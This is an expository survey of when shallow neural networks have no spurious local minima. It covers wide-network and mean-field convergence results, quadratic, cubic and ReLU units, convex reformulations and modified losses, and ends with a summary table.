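Proofs that gradient descent reaches zero loss show that training stays out of the bad regions, not that it can leave them. They track the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix JJᵀ, called the neural tangent kernel in this setting. If this eigenvalue stays above a positive number μ, the loss falls at least exponentially, whatever the rest of the landscape looks like.

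What remains is to show that the eigenvalue stays above μ. Under continuous-time gradient descent on ½‖r‖², the weights move at speed ‖Jᵀr‖ and the length of the residual vector shrinks at the rate ‖Jᵀr‖²/‖r‖. Since ‖Jᵀr‖ is at least √μ‖r‖, the residual vector shrinks at least √μ times as fast as the weights move. The weights therefore travel a total distance of at most

‖r₀‖/√μ,

where r₀ is the residual vector at the start. If the eigenvalue bound holds everywhere within that distance of the starting point, training never leaves the region and the loss goes to zero.

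Large width makes this possible. JJᵀ is a sum of m terms, one for each unit, so with random starting weights of ordinary size, μ grows in proportion to m. The initial residuals grow only like √m, because the units' random contributions partly cancel. The total distance the weights travel therefore stays bounded as m grows. Each unit's weights move only about 1/√m, so J hardly changes during training.

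The first proofs needed widths that grew as a high power of N, the number of training examples. Li and colleagues cite a requirement of order N¹⁰ units, and Ding and colleagues wrote in 2019 that every such result they knew of needed at least order N⁶. By 2020, Sun and colleagues put the minimum at order N². For 1,000 examples, these figures are 10³⁰, 10¹⁸ and one million units, ignoring constant factors. Excluding spurious valleys takes only 1,000 units.

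A network in this regime behaves like a linear model whose features are the derivatives of the network's output with respect to its weights, taken at their random starting values. Sun and colleagues point to experiments in which such linearized networks trained differently from practical ones, so the proofs may not explain why ordinary training succeeds.

### The limit of infinite width

Another line of work studies networks whose units move substantially during training. It divides the network's output by m and describes the network by the distribution of its units' weights. As m goes to infinity, gradient descent becomes a flow of this distribution, known as the mean-field limit. The predictions are linear in the distribution, so the squared loss is convex in it.

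In May 2026, Petit, Poon and Peyré proved in *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models* that if this flow converges, its limit is a global minimum. Earlier results covered ReLU units and, for networks with one output, bounded activations such as the sigmoid. The new theorems add activations such as GELU and SiLU (also called Swish), networks with several outputs, and a single transformer-style attention layer. They require an initial weight distribution that covers all of weight space, as a Gaussian does, and further conditions on the activation.

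The reason is easiest to see with one output. Let g(w) = Σᵢ rᵢσ(w·xᵢ), which is, up to scaling, the derivative of the loss with respect to the output weight of a unit with input weights w. In the three-point example, all the units are at the one position where changing their output weights does not lower the loss. At the position to which the escape path moves unit 3, g equals 5/126, so a unit there with a negative output weight lowers the loss. A finite network may have no units at such a position, but a distribution that covers all of weight space always has some. If the flow approached the bad solution, the output weights of these units would grow without limit, so the flow would not converge to that solution. Most of the proof consists of finding a region that units do not leave while their output weights grow.

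The conclusion depends on convergence, which Petit and colleagues assume without proof. It also concerns infinite time at infinite width. They show that networks follow the flow over any fixed length of time in the limit where their starting weights match the initial distribution, but this does not establish where a finite network ends up.

Welper (2026), in *Barron Approximation and locally optimal weight densities for shallow neural networks*, calls sharp quantitative bounds for finite networks an open problem and instead studies the expected error of a network whose m units are drawn at random from a distribution. In an idealized version, where the target function determines the output weights, Welper proves that this loss is convex in the distribution, so every local minimum is global. An individual network's training loss can still have spurious minima.

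For finite nonlinear networks, Petit and colleagues conclude that a general theory of training from arbitrary starting points "remains elusive". With 1,000 sigmoid units and 1,000 examples with several inputs each, the loss has no spurious valley, but for some labels it has flat spurious minima. No theorem here gives the probability that gradient descent from an ordinary random start ends at one of these minima.

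## Changing the activation, the data or the loss so that the guarantee holds

Width alone does not make every local minimum global. Several theorems guarantee that every local minimum is global for networks with nonlinear hidden units, but each also requires a change to the activation, the data, the trainable weights, or the loss.

### Quadratic units

A network of quadratic units computes xᵀSx with S = Σⱼ vⱼwⱼwⱼᵀ, and its squared loss is convex in S, as an earlier section noted. The width matters mainly because it limits the rank of S. The gradient of the loss with respect to S is

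M = Σᵢ rᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ.

Any weights at which M is zero are a global minimum, for any data. The hidden-weight equation gives only vⱼMwⱼ = 0 for each unit, so a proof has to show that M is zero at every local minimum.

Soltanolkotabi, Javanmard and Lee (2017), in *Theoretical insights into the optimization landscape of over-parameterized shallow neural networks*, use quadratic activations, fix the output weights and train only the hidden ones. If at least d output weights are positive and at least d are negative, which requires at least 2d hidden units, then for every data set all local minima are global and every saddle has a direction of negative curvature.

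If the input weights of the positive units span all d dimensions, the equations Mwⱼ = 0 force M to be zero, and the same holds for the negative units. Otherwise the input weights of the positive units are linearly dependent, so some numbers aⱼ, not all zero, satisfy Σⱼ vⱼaⱼwⱼ = 0. Move each of these units by εaⱼu, where u is any vector. The first-order changes in S cancel, as they do for copies of a split unit, and the loss changes by approximately

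ε² (Σⱼ vⱼaⱼ²) uᵀMu.

The bracket is positive, so uᵀMu ≥ 0 at a local minimum. The negative units give uᵀMu ≤ 0, so uᵀMu = 0 for every u, and M is zero.

The equation M = 0 imposes d(d + 1)/2 conditions on the N residuals. For almost all inputs, these conditions force an exact fit when d ≤ N ≤ d(d + 1)/2. With input dimension d = 10, 20 quadratic units can therefore fit any labels on 55 generic examples.

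The guarantee requires the output weights to be chosen in advance and kept fixed during training. If they are trained too, it fails at every width, as *Avoiding Spurious Local Minima in Deep Quadratic Networks* (Kazemipour, Larsen and Druckmann, 2020) shows with an example. Suppose the labels are xᵀAx for a positive definite matrix A, all hidden weights are zero and all output weights are negative. Every nearby network has outputs of zero or below, and the labels are never negative, so none has a lower loss.

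*Geometry and Optimization of Shallow Polynomial Networks* extends the example to every even power and shows that gradient descent can fail from a set of starting weights with positive volume. For quadratic units, continuous-time gradient descent keeps vⱼ² − ½‖wⱼ‖² constant, so an output weight that starts negative with vⱼ² > ½‖wⱼ‖² can never become positive. With one input and standard normal starting weights, a unit starts this way with probability 0.30, and all ten units of a ten-unit network do so with probability about seven in a million.

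Kazemipour and colleagues add αΣₖxₖ², the squared length of the input times a trainable number α, to the network's output. The gradient with respect to α is zero only when the diagonal entries of M sum to zero. They also prove that, with probability one over the random start, M has no eigenvalues of opposite signs at the bad points where training could stop. Together, these two properties make M zero. With at least d units and small enough steps, gradient descent therefore converges to a global minimum with probability one. The extra term doesn't change the lowest possible loss, because S could already include a multiple of the identity matrix. If all inputs have the same length, the extra term is an output bias.

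Another option is to fix every output weight at 1 and add weight decay. Du and Lee (2018) proved in *On the Power of Over-parametrization in Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation* that d units are then enough for the guarantee to hold, for any data and any twice differentiable convex loss. The sum of the squared hidden weights equals the sum of the diagonal entries of S, so the penalised loss is still convex in S, and a version of the same argument works. However, such a network never has a negative output, so its global minimum can fit negative labels poorly.

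Du and Lee also cover networks with fewer than d units if m(m + 1)/2 > N. They add a tiny random quadratic penalty, Σⱼ wⱼᵀCwⱼ. If the m input-weight vectors at a critical point were linearly independent, a matrix made of M, the weight decay and C would map them all to zero. That imposes m(m + 1)/2 conditions, and the N residuals are too few to satisfy them for a random C. The vectors are therefore dependent with probability one, as the argument requires. For 1,000 examples with 784 inputs, 45 units are enough, instead of 784. The guarantee holds for the perturbed loss, whose lowest value can be arbitrarily close to that of the original loss.

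When all the weights are trained and the loss is unmodified, the best available result is about spurious valleys. Venturi and colleagues needed 2d + 1 quadratic units to exclude them, and Kazemipour and colleagues listed the widths from d to 2d as open. *Geometry and Optimization of Shallow Polynomial Networks* settles those widths by proving that d units are enough. With fewer than d, some convex loss has both spurious minima and spurious valleys. Gaussian inputs are an unreliable guide to other input distributions, because the same paper shows that quadratic networks trained to match a teacher network generally have exponentially more critical points under those distributions.

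Soltanolkotabi and colleagues also tried softplus units, which their theorem does not cover. For each width, they drew ten random teacher networks, used each to generate 100 examples with ten inputs, and trained from ten starts per teacher. Every run with 13 or more units (at least 130 hidden weights) found a global minimum. These runs do not rule out spurious minima, but they suggest that training often succeeds with far fewer than N units.

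### Cubic units and a straight-line target

Cubic units behave worse, even when the target is a non-constant straight line. Ibragimov and colleagues classified every critical point for this target in networks with one input and biases, where the loss is the squared error over an interval. Networks with one or two cubic units have no global minimum here, as an earlier section explained.

The classification depends on where each unit's cube crosses zero. If the units at a critical point cross zero at three or more different inputs, the network fits the target exactly. No critical point has units that cross zero at exactly two different inputs. At every spurious minimum, all units cross zero at the midpoint of the interval. For the target x on the interval from −1 to 1, the network at a spurious minimum computes 1.4x³, the multiple of x³ that best fits the target, with a loss of 8/75 (about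 0.107). A network that outputs zero has a loss of 0.667.

These points are local minima exactly when every unit has nonzero weights and one unit contributes a positive multiple of x³ while all the others contribute negative multiples. An example with three units is 3.4x³ − x³ − x³. If two units have positive multiples, their crossing points can move in opposite directions. The changes proportional to x² then cancel, leaving a term proportional to x that brings the output closer to the target. Ding and colleagues found the same pattern for copies of a unit whose inner Hessian is negative definite, although here one eigenvalue is zero.

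Spurious minima therefore exist at every width, even where an exact fit is possible. Ibragimov and colleagues contrast this with an earlier classification for the same kind of target, in which leaky ReLU and quadratic units have no spurious minima.

### Homogeneous units with a matching penalty

Multiplying both v and w by c > 0 multiplies a ReLU unit's contribution v·max(0, w·x) and its weight decay term ½λ(‖w‖² + v²) by the same factor, c². Haeffele and Vidal (2015), in *Global Optimality in Tensor Factorization, Deep Learning, and Beyond*, used this to prove that, for ReLU networks of any width, a local minimum of the penalised loss is global if at least one unit has all its weights equal to zero.

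For the squared loss, the proof takes three steps.

- Give the zero unit the weights εw and ±ε, where w has length 1. The loss changes by ε²(λ ± Σᵢ rᵢ max(0, w·xᵢ)), up to fourth-order terms. At a local minimum this cannot be negative, so |Σᵢ rᵢ max(0, w·xᵢ)| ≤ λ for every such w.
- Scaling any other unit up or down must not lower the loss either. Adding up these conditions gives Σᵢ rᵢf(xᵢ) = −R, where R is the network's total penalty.
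- For any other network g with penalty R′, the first step gives Σᵢ rᵢg(xᵢ) ≥ −R′. Since the squared error is convex in the predictions, the error of g is at least the error of f plus Σᵢ rᵢ(g(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ)), which is at least R − R′. The penalised loss of g is therefore no lower than that of f.

With weight decay, shrinking a ReLU unit that is inactive on every example lowers the penalty without changing the predictions, so the unit's weights must be zero at a local minimum. By the theorem, a local minimum with such a unit is therefore global.

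The argument requires both homogeneity and the matching penalty. The penalised three-point example with sigmoid units lacks both and has a spurious minimum where every unit is zero.

Training can still fail when the condition holds. Take one ReLU unit with input weight w and output weight v, the example x = 1 with label 1, and weight decay λ < 1. If w starts negative, the unit never becomes active, and weight decay shrinks v and w towards zero. Gradient descent therefore converges to the origin, although the origin is not a local minimum. Setting v = w = t > 0 gives the loss ½ − (1 − λ)t² + ½t⁴, which is below the origin's loss of ½ when t is small.

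If the network has more than N units, their outputs on the N examples are linearly dependent. At a critical point, some units can therefore grow while others shrink, without changing the predictions or the total penalty, until one unit reaches zero. *Structured Low-Rank Matrix Factorization* (2017) gives this argument for matrices. Once a unit is zero, the point is either a global minimum or has a descent direction. Haeffele and Vidal conclude that purely local descent can reach a global minimum from any starting point if the network is large enough. Flat spurious minima may remain, as with Venturi and colleagues' theorem.

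### ReLU training as a convex problem

Pilanci and Ergen (2020), in *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers*, replaced the penalised ReLU problem with a convex one that has the same lowest value. They started from the fact that a finite training set allows only finitely many activation patterns, each listing the examples on which a unit is active.

For each pattern p, the convex problem has two vectors, aₚ for units with positive output weights and bₚ for units with negative ones. The prediction on example i is the sum of (aₚ − bₚ)·xᵢ over the patterns that include i. Linear inequalities make sure that each vector really produces its pattern. The problem is to minimize

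½ Σᵢ rᵢ² + λ Σₚ (‖aₚ‖ + ‖bₚ‖).

The penalty is a sum of lengths instead of squares because multiplying a unit's hidden weights by c > 0 and dividing its output weight by c leaves its output unchanged. Among these rescalings, ½(‖w‖² + v²) is smallest when ‖w‖ = |v|, where it equals ‖w‖|v|. Each nonzero vector aₚ becomes one hidden unit with w = aₚ/√‖aₚ‖ and v = √‖aₚ‖, and each nonzero bₚ becomes a unit with a negative output weight.

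*Adversarial Training of Two-Layer Polynomial and ReLU Activation Networks via Convex Optimization* (2024) restates the width condition that the network needs at least as many units as the convex solution has nonzero vectors. According to *Fast Convex Optimization for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022), some width of at most N + 1 is enough.

The convex problem takes longer to solve as the number of patterns grows. For ten examples with two inputs, it has only 80 unknowns, but *Optimal Sets and Solution Paths of ReLU Networks* (2023) gives the running time of a standard solver as order d³r³(N/r)³ʳ, where r is the rank of the input data. For 1,000 examples of rank 10, the last factor alone is 10⁶⁰. The running time is therefore polynomial in N only when the rank is fixed.

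The original loss can still have spurious minima even though its lowest value equals that of the convex problem. In Pilanci and Ergen's experiment on one-dimensional data, stochastic gradient descent got stuck when the network was narrow, while solving the convex problem gave the optimum. *The Convex Landscape of Neural Networks* (2023) explains such results by showing that every stationary point of the network's loss is a global optimum of a smaller convex problem that contains only some of the activation patterns. A spurious minimum is therefore the best network for its own patterns, but it lacks at least one pattern that the true optimum needs.

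Boursier and colleagues report that later work used the convex problem to study the shape of the penalised loss. Yifei Wang and colleagues (2022) and Kim and colleagues (2025) proved that in a sufficiently wide network this loss has no spurious valleys and its global minima form a connected set. They give no explicit width. Their results rule out strict spurious minima but not flat ones.

### Replacing the loss

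Ge, Lee and Ma designed a new loss in 2017 for the case where a teacher network labels Gaussian inputs. In its simplest form, the teacher has positive output weights aᵢ and as many orthogonal weight vectors tᵢ of length 1 as there are inputs. Up to constants, the loss for the student's vectors wⱼ is

Σᵢ aᵢ Σⱼ≠ₖ (tᵢ·wⱼ)²(tᵢ·wₖ)² − μ Σᵢ aᵢ Σⱼ (tᵢ·wⱼ)⁴ + λ Σⱼ (‖wⱼ‖² − 1)².

This loss can be computed without knowing the tᵢ because, for Gaussian inputs, averaging the labels times suitable fourth-degree polynomials in the inputs gives the first two sums. The first sum is zero only if no teacher vector overlaps with two student vectors. Since the last term keeps every student vector close to length 1, each one must then match a different teacher vector. For small μ and large λ, Ge, Lee and Ma proved that every local minimum recovers the teacher's vectors, up to their order, their signs and a small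 error in length. The proof assumes that the inputs are Gaussian and that a teacher generated the labels, and neither is true of real data.

Another approach keeps the original loss and adds a unit. Zimmermann and colleagues compare their linear skip connection with a 2018 result by Liang and colleagues, who remove bad local minima from certain classification losses by adding one exponential unit with a penalty. The mechanism is easy to follow for the squared loss. Add a·exp(u·x + c) to the output of any network and ½λa² to the loss. At a critical point, the equations for c and a are

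a Σᵢ rᵢ exp(u·xᵢ + c) = 0 and Σᵢ rᵢ exp(u·xᵢ + c) + λa = 0.

Multiplying the second equation by a and using the first gives λa² = 0, so a = 0 and the extra unit outputs zero. At a local minimum, u can then vary without changing the loss, so Σᵢ rᵢ exp(u·xᵢ) = 0 for every u in a small ball, and hence for every u. If the inputs are distinct, all the residuals must be zero. The original network therefore fits the data exactly at every local minimum, whatever its width or activation.

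The parabola unit, with its single example labelled 1, shows the problem. If continuous-time gradient descent starts at the unit's spurious minimum v = w = 1, with a = c = 0 and u fixed at zero, the gradient with respect to v and w stays zero, so they never move. The remaining loss, a multiple of (1 − aeᶜ)² + λa², has no critical point. Gradient descent sends c to infinity and a to zero while aeᶜ tends to 1. The total loss falls to zero, but the original unit still outputs 0 instead of 1.

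Sohl-Dickstein and Kawaguchi made this objection in general form in 2019. Let L(θ) be any differentiable loss whose lowest value is zero, whether or not it comes from a neural network, and consider

L(θ)(1 + (aeᶜ − 1)²) + λa².

The same two steps show that every critical point has L(θ) = 0. But at a spurious minimum of L, θ stays where it is while c goes to infinity. The construction uses no property of the problem, so it cannot have made the problem easier. It only moves the spurious minima to infinity, where they do not count as local minima.

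In 2019 Liang, Sun and Srikant proved that, for a large class of wide networks with suitable penalties, every local minimum is global and the loss does not keep decreasing along any path to infinity. Their guarantee holds for almost every penalty in the family they study, much as Du and Lee's holds for almost every random matrix. Kawaguchi and Kaelbling extended the extra-unit theorem to regression in 2020, but they also described how the method fails when the parameters diverge.

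Ordinary weight decay avoids the objection. It penalises every weight, so the loss grows without limit as the weights do, and a descending path stays bounded. The objection does apply to a penalty on a alone, because c can still diverge. Penalising c too would prevent this, but it would add a term to the equation for c, and the proof that a = 0 would no longer work.

### Conditions for one hidden layer

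The table covers networks with one output, and the loss is the squared training loss unless a row names another. A width of "any" means that the conclusion does not depend on m.

| Activation | Data | Width | Exact learning assumed? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Any | Any | No | Every local minimum is global |
| Slope never zero, such as sigmoid or tanh | Linearly independent inputs | Any | No | Every local minimum is an exact fit |
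| Continuous, and nonzero at each of its own minima and maxima | One example with nonzero input and label | Any | No | No spurious local minimum |
| Sigmoid with biases | Three different scalar inputs whose best-fitting line is not horizontal | Any | No | No spurious local minimum |
| Any differentiable | Any | Any | No | A critical point where the Jacobian has rank N is an exact fit |
| Any continuous | Any | m ≥ N | No | No spurious valley, but flat spurious minima can exist |
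| Leaky ReLU with fixed random factors on its slopes | Almost all inputs | md ≥ N | No | Every differentiable local minimum is an exact fit |
| ReLU | Almost all inputs | m ≥ N/d and of order log(N/(εd)) | No | All but a fraction ε of activation tables have no bad differentiable minimum with nonzero output weights |
| ReLU, output weights fixed at 1 | Gaussian population, two teacher vectors of length 1 at most 90° apart | 2 | Yes | No spurious minimum with both student vectors nonzero |
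| ReLU with a linear skip | Gaussian population, teacher vectors in a plane, positive teacher output weights | At least the teacher's | Yes | Every local minimum with non-negative output weights is an exact fit |
| Quadratic, fixed output weights, at least d of each sign | Any | m ≥ 2d | No | Every local minimum is global |
| Quadratic, output weights fixed at 1, weight decay | Any | m ≥ d | No | Every local minimum of the penalised loss is global |
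| The same, with a tiny random penalty | Any | m(m + 1)/2 > N | No | Every local minimum of the perturbed loss is global |
| Quadratic, all weights trained | Any | m ≥ d | No | No spurious valley, but spurious minima can exist |
| Quadratic, plus a trainable multiple of the input's squared length | Any | m ≥ d | No | Gradient descent from a random start reaches a global minimum |
| Cubic with biases | Straight-line target on an interval, population loss | Any | No | Spurious minima exist, and exact fits need at least three units |
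| ReLU with weight decay | Any | Any | No | A local minimum with a zero unit is global |
| ReLU, loss designed by Ge, Lee and Ma | Gaussian population, orthogonal teacher vectors | Same as the teacher's | Yes | Every local minimum recovers the teacher's vectors approximately |
| Any differentiable, plus a penalised exponential unit | Distinct inputs | Any | Yes, or no local minimum exists | Every local minimum is an exact fit, but descent can diverge |
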